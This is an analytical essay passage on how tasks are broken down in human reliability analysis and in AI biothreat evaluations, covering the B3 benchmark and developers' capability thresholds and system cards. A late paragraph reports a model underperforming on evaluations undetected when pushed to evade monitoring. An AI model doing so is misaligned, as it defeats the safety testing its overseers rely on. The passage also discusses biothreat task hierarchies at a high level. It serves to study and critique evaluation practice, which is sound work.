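In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP and two methods used in Britain, HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) and JHEDI (Justification of Human Error Data Information). Thirty analysts, ten for each method, estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose real error rates the researchers knew. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real rate.

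That is useful for telling common errors from rare ones, but the margin is wide. If the real rate is 1 in 100, any estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 falls within it. For a task with ten independent steps that must all succeed, using the lowest or highest of those estimates for every step gives a 1% or 65% chance of failure, when the right answer is about 10%. Mistakes in different directions would partly cancel out, but those of a consistently optimistic analyst would not.

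Kirwan's analysts didn't have to decide what to assess, and neither did the people who predicted errors from a finished HTA. Other studies have tested what happens when analysts make that decision.

### Fifteen teams and one task

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, asked 15 teams from 11 countries to analyse the same work at a nuclear plant. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes the two cases they analysed. One covered routine testing and maintenance, and the other covered operators who had to diagnose and correct a malfunction.

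*Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014) describes how the organisers had to run the exercise in three phases. In the first, the teams chose which human failures to analyse, and chose such different ones that nobody could compare the results directly. In the second, the organisers defined the failure, but the teams still divided it into steps in different ways. Some divided it more finely and got lower probabilities, which the study described as unrealistically low because the teams hadn't allowed properly for dependence. In the third, the organisers supplied both the breakdown and the event tree.

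Boring and Joe say that different task breakdowns contributed significantly to the differences between the teams' estimates, but they give no percentage. The contribution must have been large if the organisers ended up setting the breakdown themselves.

Two teams could agree on how likely an operator is to make a mistake and still differ a hundredfold on the overall risk. Suppose both estimate a 0.05 chance that the operator leaves a valve open. The first team uses that as its final figure. The second adds two chances to catch the mistake, an indicator light and a colleague's check, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, and multiplies the three probabilities to get 0.0005. If the second team instead assumed high dependence between the failures, each check would fail 55% of the time and the result would be 0.015.

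A finer breakdown can also raise the estimate. If an analyst divides one action into ten necessary parts and gives each an error probability of 0.01, the whole action's chance of failure rises to nearly 10%. Boring and Joe warn that this can happen in computer simulations that model very small subtasks.

In their account, THERP originally had a rule that would have helped analysts set task boundaries. Analysts used its dependence formulas within a task, between closely related steps, and ended the task where dependence between steps ended. Later analysts mostly use the formulas between tasks, which Boring and Joe call a widespread misapplication. HTA's p × c rule can't replace the original rule, because analysts can use it to decide when to stop dividing a task but not which steps belong together.

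More recent tests compare analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews in a simulator. One is the International HRA Empirical Study (pilot phase: Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009; second phase: U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2011). The researchers found weaknesses in every method. But most methods were tested with only one team of analysts, so it was hard to separate the quality of a method from the skill of the team. An American follow-up had nine teams and assigned two teams to most methods. Teams using the same method still disagreed, partly because they had understood the scenario differently.

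Simulator tests can't show how accurate the smallest probability estimates are. If 14 crews each attempt an action that crews fail 1% of the time, there is an 87% chance that none of them will fail. Even if the real failure rate were 10%, that chance would be 23%. The American researchers therefore also assessed how difficult each action was for the crews, so that they could check the analysts' rankings even when nobody failed. A method that ranks actions correctly can help a plant decide where to improve its training, but its estimate of the total risk may still be far off.

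### Branches that nobody drew

This arithmetic covers only the failures in the tree. Nuclear analysts usually start with a piece of equipment that could fail and work down to the human actions that could cause it. Boring and Joe find that this works well for steps that operators might skip, because those steps are in the written procedure, but less well for actions operators might take that no procedure mentions.

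It can also miss mistakes made in design, maintenance or management long before an accident if the analyst models only the control room. Boring and Joe cite an analysis of serious events at American nuclear plants that identified 270 human errors. Among these, the earlier mistakes were four times as common as errors by the people operating the plant at the time.

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether experienced people would notice such large gaps. They used a fault tree, a diagram that in this case showed reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The researchers asked people to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other groups did the same with a tree that lacked three of the six main branches. If those groups had noticed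 what was missing, they should have moved those failures to "all other problems".

Slovic and colleagues give these averages for the share assigned to "all other problems":

| Group and missing branches | Full tree | Cut tree | Correct share for the cut tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
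| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The "correct" shares come from the groups that saw the full tree, so they show what people believed about cars, not how often cars fail. In the first row, the students moved only about a sixth of the missing share, and most of the rest went to the branches they could see. A second study produced the same pattern, and people who saw a cut tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start.

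The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That description seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share, more than twice as much as students with the same tree. There were only 29 mechanics, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), also reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they too failed to adjust fully.

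How an analyst draws the tree can also matter when nothing is missing. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of the 1978 study), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report that splitting one branch into two made the problem it described seem more important. Adding more detail to the tree had only small effects.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. People may find it hard to think of problems that nobody has listed, or be unsure which branch a problem belongs to. They may also trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested explanations like these. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers another explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. In the car experiment, an equal share for "all other problems" would be 14% with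 seven categories and 25% with four. Starting from those shares would raise the estimate for "all other problems" when the tree is cut, but not nearly enough.

In five studies, this bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated some related experiments with 603 people, but not the one with the car. They found the effect in most of the judgment tasks, though it was weaker than in the original studies, and found no consistent support for it when people had to choose between bets.

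An "other" category is therefore a poor safeguard for a threat model, because people will probably underestimate it. Leaving out a whole route to a harm makes the total risk look too low, while leaving out a necessary step makes a listed route look too easy.

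## The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark: from a hierarchy of tasks to test questions

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides a job into tasks to decide which questions to put to an AI model, whereas nuclear analysts do so to estimate how often people will fail at the job. The framework, described in three papers from December 2025, is the most explicit published use of a task hierarchy to build an AI evaluation. So far it covers only weapons made from bacteria. The researchers first built the hierarchy, then turned it into a set of prompts called the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), and then tried the prompts on one model.

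### What is wrong with a loose set of questions

The researchers have three objections to existing biological benchmarks. The questions aren't linked to each other or to the stages of an attack, so a total score doesn't show where a model could help. The benchmarks also ignore the actor's skill, although advice that greatly helps a low-skilled terrorist may be useless to a state weapons programme. And they concentrate on biology, although an attacker also has to solve practical problems such as keeping the project secret.

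Their example of a loose set of questions is *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The example is a little unfair, since WMDP's makers also designed threat models before they wrote the questions. The new framework mainly adds a label to each question that links it to a task.

Ackerman and colleagues compare two models on 100 questions to show what a total score can hide. The first model answers 40 correctly and the second answers 50, so the second looks more dangerous. When the questions are sorted into ten groups of ten, the first model answers four correctly in every group, while the second answers all ten correctly in five groups and none in the other five.

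In the original example, each group measures a different "risk metric", such as the accuracy of an answer or the damage it could do. This is an awkward way to sort questions, because one answer can be both accurate and damaging. The example works better if each group covers one task:

| | Model that scores 40 | Model that scores 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 50 |
| Tasks with at least one correct answer | 10 | 5 |
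| Tasks with every answer correct | 0 | 5 |

If one good answer is enough to get an actor through a task, the model that scores 40 is more dangerous, because it helps with all ten tasks. If each task requires all ten answers, that model doesn't get an actor through any task, while the other model gets them through five. Those five are little use to a novice who also needs help with the rest, but they might be all the help a trained microbiologist needs. They might even form a complete route, if the remaining tasks belong to an alternative one. So even with scores sorted by task, an evaluator needs to know who the actor is and what route they plan to take.

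### Nine categories and 117 tasks

The researchers drafted an outline from earlier work on bioterrorism and asked ten biosecurity experts what was missing or wrong. The experts' current and former employers included the White House science office, the FBI and several universities. The final outline had nine categories, divided into 27 elements. The same ten experts then listed the tasks that an attacker would have to carry out for each element, or that would make success more likely. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 117 tasks. The last column of the table shows how many questions they later wrote for those tasks.

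| Category | Elements | Tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 |
| 2. Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 |
| 3. Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 |
| 4. Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 |
| 5. Production | 4 | 20 | 268 |
| 6. Weaponisation | 3 | 10 | 113 |
| 7. Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 |
| 8. Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 9. Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 |
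| Total | 27 | 117 | 1,361 |

The experts labelled each task as essential or merely helpful. They also recorded whether it applies to every attack or depends on the bacterium, the attacker's objective or the route, and whether it is technical, operational or both. At the supermarket checkout, working out the total would be essential, offering help with packing helpful, and handling a cheque needed only on some routes. Finally, the experts guessed how much a language model could help with each task.

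The researchers give no stop rule like HTA's p × c. They asked experts for broad steps that would stay much the same for at least five years. This should keep the benchmark from going out of date quickly, but it also steers the experts towards methods they already know. Experts may also leave out steps they no longer notice, as they do in industry, and these experts started with the elements they knew best.

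The researchers also excluded tasks common to many kinds of terrorism, so the list is deliberately not exhaustive in Annett's sense. An attacker still has to do those tasks, and B3 doesn't measure a model's help with them. This exclusion is in tension with the complaint that other benchmarks neglect the practical side.

The panel that validated the hierarchy had also helped to write it. No second panel built one independently, so nobody knows how reliable the hierarchy is. Independent breakdowns of the same job can differ widely, as the 15 nuclear teams of the 1980s showed.

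### Why "chain" became "schema"

Biosecurity researchers often call the steps towards an attack a "biothreat chain". After hearing from their experts, Ackerman and colleagues called their version the Bacterial Biothreat Schema instead, because the process often isn't linear. Some elements normally follow one another, but an attacker may return to an earlier one, and different routes can lead to the same end.

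Multiplying the chances of success at each step to get an overall figure makes sense if the steps are independent and must all succeed, but the figure could be much too low if an actor can retry steps or take alternative routes.

HTA would record the loops and routes in plans, and the schema has none. Its labels could supply part of a plan by showing which tasks have to succeed on a given route, but they wouldn't show the order of the tasks or what would lead an attacker to go back and try again.

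### From 2,991 questions to 1,010 prompts

Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote questions that an attacker might ask to learn how to do each task. In HTA's terms, they were listing knowledge requirements. At least three people wrote questions for every task, and five for tasks where the panel thought a model could help extensively. The group produced 2,991 questions, about 26 per task.

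The researchers cut more than half of these questions, leaving 1,361. They removed any that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside questions about terrorism in general, along with a few that were too specific and read more like finished prompts.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (2025), Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues turned the hierarchy into prompts. They gathered more than 7,000 candidates from three sources: people writing prompts online, red teams (people who play attackers) and existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates, poor prompts and those that an ordinary search could easily answer. This left 1,010 prompts, about one in seven.

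The search test is how the framework deals with uplift. If a search engine can't easily answer a prompt, the researchers reason, then a good answer from the model must provide some uplift. They recorded four reasons why search fell short:

- The information might not be online.
- The question needed further analysis.
- Finding everything would take a long time, possibly several hours.
- The search gave an inaccurate answer.

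This is much cheaper than testing people with and without the model, but it provides weaker evidence. Having to search for a few hours would hardly stop an attacker who has months. An answer better than anything a search engine finds may also still not help someone who lacks the skill to use it.

### A task list for vetted users only

Ackerman and colleagues published the categories and elements because they thought these were too general to add anything to the existing literature. They restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could give an attacker a step-by-step "blueprint". Researchers call this an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm.

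A task hierarchy is a greater hazard than a loose set of questions because somebody has already found the steps and put them in order. The case for withholding it therefore gets stronger as the analysis improves. But the researchers also present their structure as open to examination and criticism, and critics without access see only the top two levels, so they can't check whether the tasks overlap, whether an essential one is missing or whether the experts labelled them sensibly.

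The same trade-off affects other evaluations. Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that secrecy may reduce information hazards but makes it harder to verify or compare evaluations. Openness also has a drawback, since Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight AI developers, found that the publicly described benchmarks had all saturated rapidly. B3 has no answer key for a model to learn, which may help it stay useful for longer, but experts have to read every response.

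### Rating the responses

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the prompts on an open-source model whose name they withheld. After they removed refusals and nonsensical answers, 942 responses remained. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biosecurity or covert operations each rated roughly 200 to 400 of them.

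The experts rated accuracy, completeness and safety from 0 to 10. On the safety scale, a high rating means a dangerous response, so "hazard" is a clearer name for that scale. They also rated how novel the response was and how likely a user would be to accept it rather than look elsewhere. The researchers set two thresholds, 6 for people who want to avoid risk and 8 for people who will tolerate more risk.

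| Measure | Average rating | Responses at 6 or above | Responses at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.3 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.8 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 3.4 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The choice of threshold therefore changes the headline result tenfold, and the wording of the scales helps to show which figure to take seriously. A response that scores 6 for accuracy is mostly right but has at least one significant error, and one that scores 6 for completeness covers most of the steps but needs several more to ensure success. A response could reach the lower threshold on all three measures and still not enable anyone to complete the task. A response that scores 8 for accuracy and completeness has only minor errors and includes every essential step, though it might still not be detailed enough.

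Instructions that are complete for a microbiologist may have large gaps for a novice, but the completeness scale doesn't specify who will carry out the task. The researchers included non-experts among the question writers to represent less skilled attackers, but the pilot's results don't separate the non-experts' questions from the experts'.

Other evaluators are often vague about the actor too. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that one specified an attacker's education, time and budget, while others used labels such as "low-skilled" without explanation or described no actor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, includes sample text describing a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A rater with that description could at least ask whether this group would understand the answer.

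### Throwing out the odd rating

To combine the ratings, the researchers took the median for each response on each scale, discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from that median, and took the median of the rest. Suppose three experts rate a response 3, 7 and 8 for completeness. The median is 7 and the limit is 2.5 points, so the researchers discard the 3, and the new median is 7.5.

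Across the pilot, the rule moved the medians by less than 2%, so it can't have changed the averages much. It could matter more for a single response. If four experts give ratings of 2, 2, 8 and 8, the median is 5 and the rule discards all four. In the first example, the expert who gave a 3 may have been the only one to notice a missing step. The raters had different specialisms and received responses at random, so the expert who disagreed might also have been the only one who knew the subject.

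The pilot study's results don't include a measure of how well the raters agreed. The Delta evaluators who watched the same flight often disagreed about what the crew had done, and judging whether written advice would work in practice is probably no easier.

### Figures that don't agree

The researchers also report an "either" measure, intended as an upper bound on the risk, which counts responses that reach the threshold for hazard or for both accuracy and completeness. The overall share is 47.6% at the lower threshold and 14.3% at the higher one. But the shares for the nine categories range from 76% to 94% at the lower threshold and from 55% to 78% at the higher one. These numbers can't all be right, because an overall share can't be smaller than the share in every category.

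The overall figures are more believable than the category figures. A response can count only if it passes on hazard or completeness, and at the lower threshold those two shares add up to 60.1%, so the overall figure can't be higher than that. The category figures seem to include responses that passed on any one measure, even accuracy alone, and nearly nine in ten responses passed on accuracy.

The error affects the researchers' letter grades for the model. On the "either" measure, the model gets a C overall at the lower threshold but an F in every category. Its final grade of B+ is the average of that C and two As, one for passing on all three measures and one for a weighted risk score. With an F in place of the C, the average would be a B−.

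The number of responses is also unclear. The researchers say that 124 responses, or 10.1%, exceeded the lower threshold for the weighted risk score, but 124 is 13% of 942. Working backwards from the percentages in each category gives a total of about 1,228 responses, which matches the 10.1%. They don't explain the difference. The same calculation suggests that only about 29 responses concerned operational security, roughly 2% of the total, although that category has 11% of the tasks. If so, the pilot barely tested one of the practical subjects that the researchers had criticized other benchmarks for neglecting.

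The formula for the weighted risk score has a problem too. As printed, it multiplies two parts:

(hazard × 5) × (accuracy × completeness ÷ 2)

It then adjusts the result for novelty, refusals and how likely users are to accept the answer. With the average ratings, the two parts are about 17.2 and 17.4. Their product is about 298, but the reported average score is 32.81. If the researchers meant to add the two parts, the result would be 34.5 and the maximum before adjustments would be 100. Those figures fit the reported average and the thresholds of 55 and 70 much better.

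Adding the two parts of the score would let a high rating on one make up for a low rating on the other. Before adjustments, a perfectly accurate and complete answer would reach the lower threshold with a hazard rating of only 1, close to "definitely safe". The share of responses that pass on all three measures is easier to interpret, since a thorough but harmless response doesn't count as a pass.

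### Could anyone complete a task?

Ackerman and colleagues conclude that the model poses a relatively low biosecurity risk and that B3 is a viable way to assess such risks quickly. The pilot shows that experts can rate hundreds of long answers and trace each one to part of an attack. The conclusion about risk is harder to support, because the results are shares of prompts, and nobody has tested how those shares relate to what an attacker could do.

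The pilot reports results by category and never by task, so its pass rate doesn't show how the good answers are spread across tasks. Suppose each of the 117 tasks had eight responses, for a total of 936, and 94 of them (about 10%) passed on all three measures. Those 94 could cover nearly all the questions for 12 tasks and none for the rest, or one question for each of 94 tasks. The researchers raise the same objection to loose question sets. They also don't use the labels to show whether the model gave good answers for every essential task on any route.

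Even if a model answered well on every task, that wouldn't show that a user could carry out the tasks, since written tests only roughly predicted hands-on skill among American troops. The pilot tests some of the knowledge the tasks require, but it rates each response separately, so it doesn't test the plans that link tasks together in HTA. It can't show whether the model would give consistent advice from one step to the next or help a user recover from a mistake.

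### Later benchmarks and a test with novices

*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework with making benchmarks more realistic but criticises it as "primarily task-centric". It says the framework lacks an explicit scale of escalation and doesn't cover the whole life cycle of misuse. The life-cycle criticism seems only partly fair, since the nine categories run from the decision to seek a weapon to its use.

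The point about escalation is stronger. Their own scale runs from 0 for a refusal, through general discussion and abstract steps, to 3 for something resembling a workable process. B3's completeness scale partly overlaps with this, but a reader has to combine it with the other scales to see how close a response comes to practical help. Neither scale measures whether a user could follow the advice.

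Provatas and colleagues also tested one model on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. It scored 74.6% by itself and 78.5% as an agent that could search and work in steps. The B3 pilot rated single answers to single prompts, so it may understate what a model can do with tools.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing tasks that match the steps of a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can combine the results to estimate whether a model could complete the pathway. It also prefers to check a model's output with software, which avoids disagreements between raters. But the benchmark has only three tasks and, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't cover every step. B3 covers far more of the pathway but tests only written advice.

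Both kinds of benchmark can lose their usefulness as models improve. In August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues reported in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were mostly in the difficult ones. B3's makers chose prompts that are hard to answer with a search engine, but these prompts may not separate one model from another, and a pilot with one model can't show whether they do.

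Three researchers who developed the framework have since worked with Amazon on a study that fills some of the gaps, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The study had 527 people with limited relevant training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some used a pre-release model from the start, and others had only public tools such as a search engine. One group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. The researchers set a maximum level of education or experience for each subject area, and a minimum for all but nuclear, so the study defines the actor much more clearly than B3 does.

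Experts rated each step of a plan and estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. If two raters differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale, the researchers brought in another rater instead of discarding a score. They also went back to the term "threat chain" and listed the steps in a fixed order.

The results give reason for caution about inferring uplift from good answers. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 19% of the biological plans written with its help, above the researchers' threshold of 10%. Yet the biological plans showed no material uplift, defined as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale in both new and revised plans. Only one of the four subjects, radiological weapons, met that standard, and it no longer did after the developers added safeguards. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so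 the estimates of success are expert judgments.

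## AI developers' biological evaluations: from threat stages to release decisions

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark graded one test model, and no decision depended on the result. AI developers run similar tests before selling a model, and the results help decide whether they release it and with what safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, which set how much help with a weapon a model can offer before it needs stronger protection.

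### Five stages and a causal pathway

OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. These stages are roughly the top level of an HTA, but they don't include its plans.

OpenAI's 2024 study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, tested people on five stages of creating a biological threat. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students did written tasks for each stage. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, accuracy averaged 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study didn't estimate anyone's chance of completing all five stages.

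The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, also sets conditions for deciding which risks to track. The company must be able to identify a plausible causal pathway from the model's capability to severe harm. The risk must also be measurable, severe, new compared with what existed before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The pathway condition excludes vague fears, but a plausible pathway can still be far too coarse to build tests from.

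### Who needs help, and with what

The thresholds of the three developers look like this:

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons | CB-2: could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a novel weapon |
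| Google DeepMind (2025) | CBRN uplift 1: helps actors with low to medium resources, adding severe expected harm | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between a beginner with a known weapon and an expert with a new one. In Musheno's terms, the two cases are different ladders and different gates. None of the definitions specifies the actor's budget or deadline.

A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline as well as the actor. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools available in 2021. Suppose a novice completes 20 of 100 written tasks with the tools of 2021, 50 with today's public tools (which include other AI models) and 55 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 35 tasks over the 2021 tools but only five over today's. If developers always used today's tools as the baseline, each model in a long series could add five tasks without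 looking alarming. But the 2021 baseline can make a model look dangerous even when withholding it would achieve little, because attackers already have something nearly as good.

Google DeepMind explains more fully how it derives a threshold from a threat. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework 3*, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. This resembles the search for bottlenecks, and it should keep evaluators from testing skills that make no difference.

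The minimal set of skills is less clear when there are several paths. If one path needs skills A and B and another needs B and C, neither pair is the only minimal set. An evaluator who tests only A and B could clear a model that is good at B and C.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind built its scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and staff judgment. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain because there is little history to base them on. The company's later *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* describes the capability levels as one important part of deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so reaching or missing a level doesn't determine the decision on its own.

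### What the developers test

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety and capabilities, with each major model. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts the biological tests into those for the High threshold, those for the Critical threshold, and those that are only informative. Turner (2026) quotes several of the newer tests in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

One evaluation covers ideation, the first stage. OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker with no specialist knowledge might when looking for an idea. The experts found the model weak at ideation and said it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. This is some reassurance about the first stage, though it rests on the judgment of only two people. An attacker who already has an idea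 doesn't need help with ideation, so the finding is little evidence of how much the model would help with the other four stages.

Another test, by Sequitur Research, comes closer to covering the whole task. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan checks on the results, which would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, interpret data and recover from its own mistakes, with no human guidance once a run had started. This tests integration skill, which separate questions leave out. But OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be worrying. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it is more relevant to the Critical threshold than to a novice working at home.

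OpenAI has a reference point for some of its question-based tests. For the *GPT-5* system card, 12 scientists with doctorates answered questions about what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. This is a demanding standard, but it measures something different from the High threshold. A model can diagnose failed experiments better than most experts and still not help a novice complete an experiment successfully, because the novice first has to notice the failure and describe it to the model.

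Anthropic has used a wider mix of tests. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) included trials in which people planned how to acquire a weapon, probing by experts, long virology tasks and questions about weapons. In 2026 Anthropic shifted its focus to the higher threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic training, so it now asks whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. It uses both automated tests and tests run by people. The newest automated test that MCNAIR knew of, a sequence-design task, dates from May 2026.

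The chapter on these weapons in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat modelling, two sets of capability levels, further fixed tests and testing by outsiders. The threat modelling takes about one page, and the assessment against the critical capability levels about five. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company concluded that the model's information was accurate and sometimes usable, but generally not complete or detailed enough to significantly help an actor with low to medium resources. That judgment depends on who is reading the answer, as does the completeness scale in the bacterial benchmark.

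All these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. Unlike trainee cashiers and pilots, who want to pass, a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, mostly by instructing it to do so. OpenAI's other tests suggested that the model was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Still, a low score is the main evidence that a model is safe to release, and it's weaker evidence if the model can underperform on purpose. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon examines this possibility in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

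### When the results disagreed

Anthropic weighed mixed results in its May 2025 decision about Claude Opus 4. The model outperformed its predecessors in some areas of biology knowledge and in tool use, but its results on weapons knowledge were uneven.

In the trial with people, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated before the trial that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

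The model passed under that rule, but Anthropic still released it under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections. Anthropic describes this as a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons.

The uncertainty in the trial supports that choice. Each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (if the true averages were 38% for the control group and 50% for the other group) or as high as 6.3 (if they were 12% and 76%). These extremes are unlikely, because both averages would have to be off by the full margin in opposite directions, but the trial was too imprecise to show that the ratio was below 2.8. That threshold was itself a rough calculation from a threat model, and the scores were for written plans that nobody carried out.

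OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. The *ChatGPT agent* system card says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but the company treated the launch as High anyway. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5's main reasoning model.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model meets CB-1 and judges, "with some uncertainty", that it doesn't meet CB-2. The company kept the same biological safeguards. In 2025, by contrast, it had treated a lower threshold as met when it couldn't rule that out.

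These decisions may be consistent. The evidence may have been clearer the second time, and the model already had the protections for CB-1, so it would have had some safeguards whichever way Anthropic decided. Anthropic's policy had also changed. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the February 2026 version puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. An overall assessment can take account of evidence that a fixed rule would ignore, but it makes it harder for outsiders to predict what a set of results will lead to, or to tell afterwards whether the company followed its policy.

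### From a rating to a release

Under its framework, OpenAI can release a model that reaches the lower threshold, High, if the model has adequate safeguards. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models have a High rating for biological and chemical capability, and OpenAI released both in November.

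Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's biological safeguards allow it to offer that version to everyone. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, so Anthropic controls who gets the additional capabilities.

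Safeguards can block harmless requests, and how often they do depends partly on how finely a developer can separate dangerous tasks from ordinary ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% because too many were harmless. It kept the block on work such as virology and toxicology. A good task analysis should help developers make this separation, because it shows which knowledge an attacker needs and which an ordinary student needs too.

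Outside tests can also change a model before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability and no clear jump. It also found that an early version, with the separate filters switched off, rarely refused the requests in one of its misuse tests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change repaired a second line of defence, the model's own refusals. This second line adds less protection than it seems to if the model and the filters tend to miss the same requests.

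### How outsiders rate the developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge.

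Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 25% on the criterion for published risk models. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas, so the companies have less to learn from one another there.

Most of the companies also scored close to zero for committing to look for unknown risks. The frameworks focus mostly on categories the companies have already listed, much as the students and mechanics focused on the branches of the car fault tree.

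These scores cover written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring takes judgment. OpenAI could therefore score 25% for published risk models and still have excellent ones in private.

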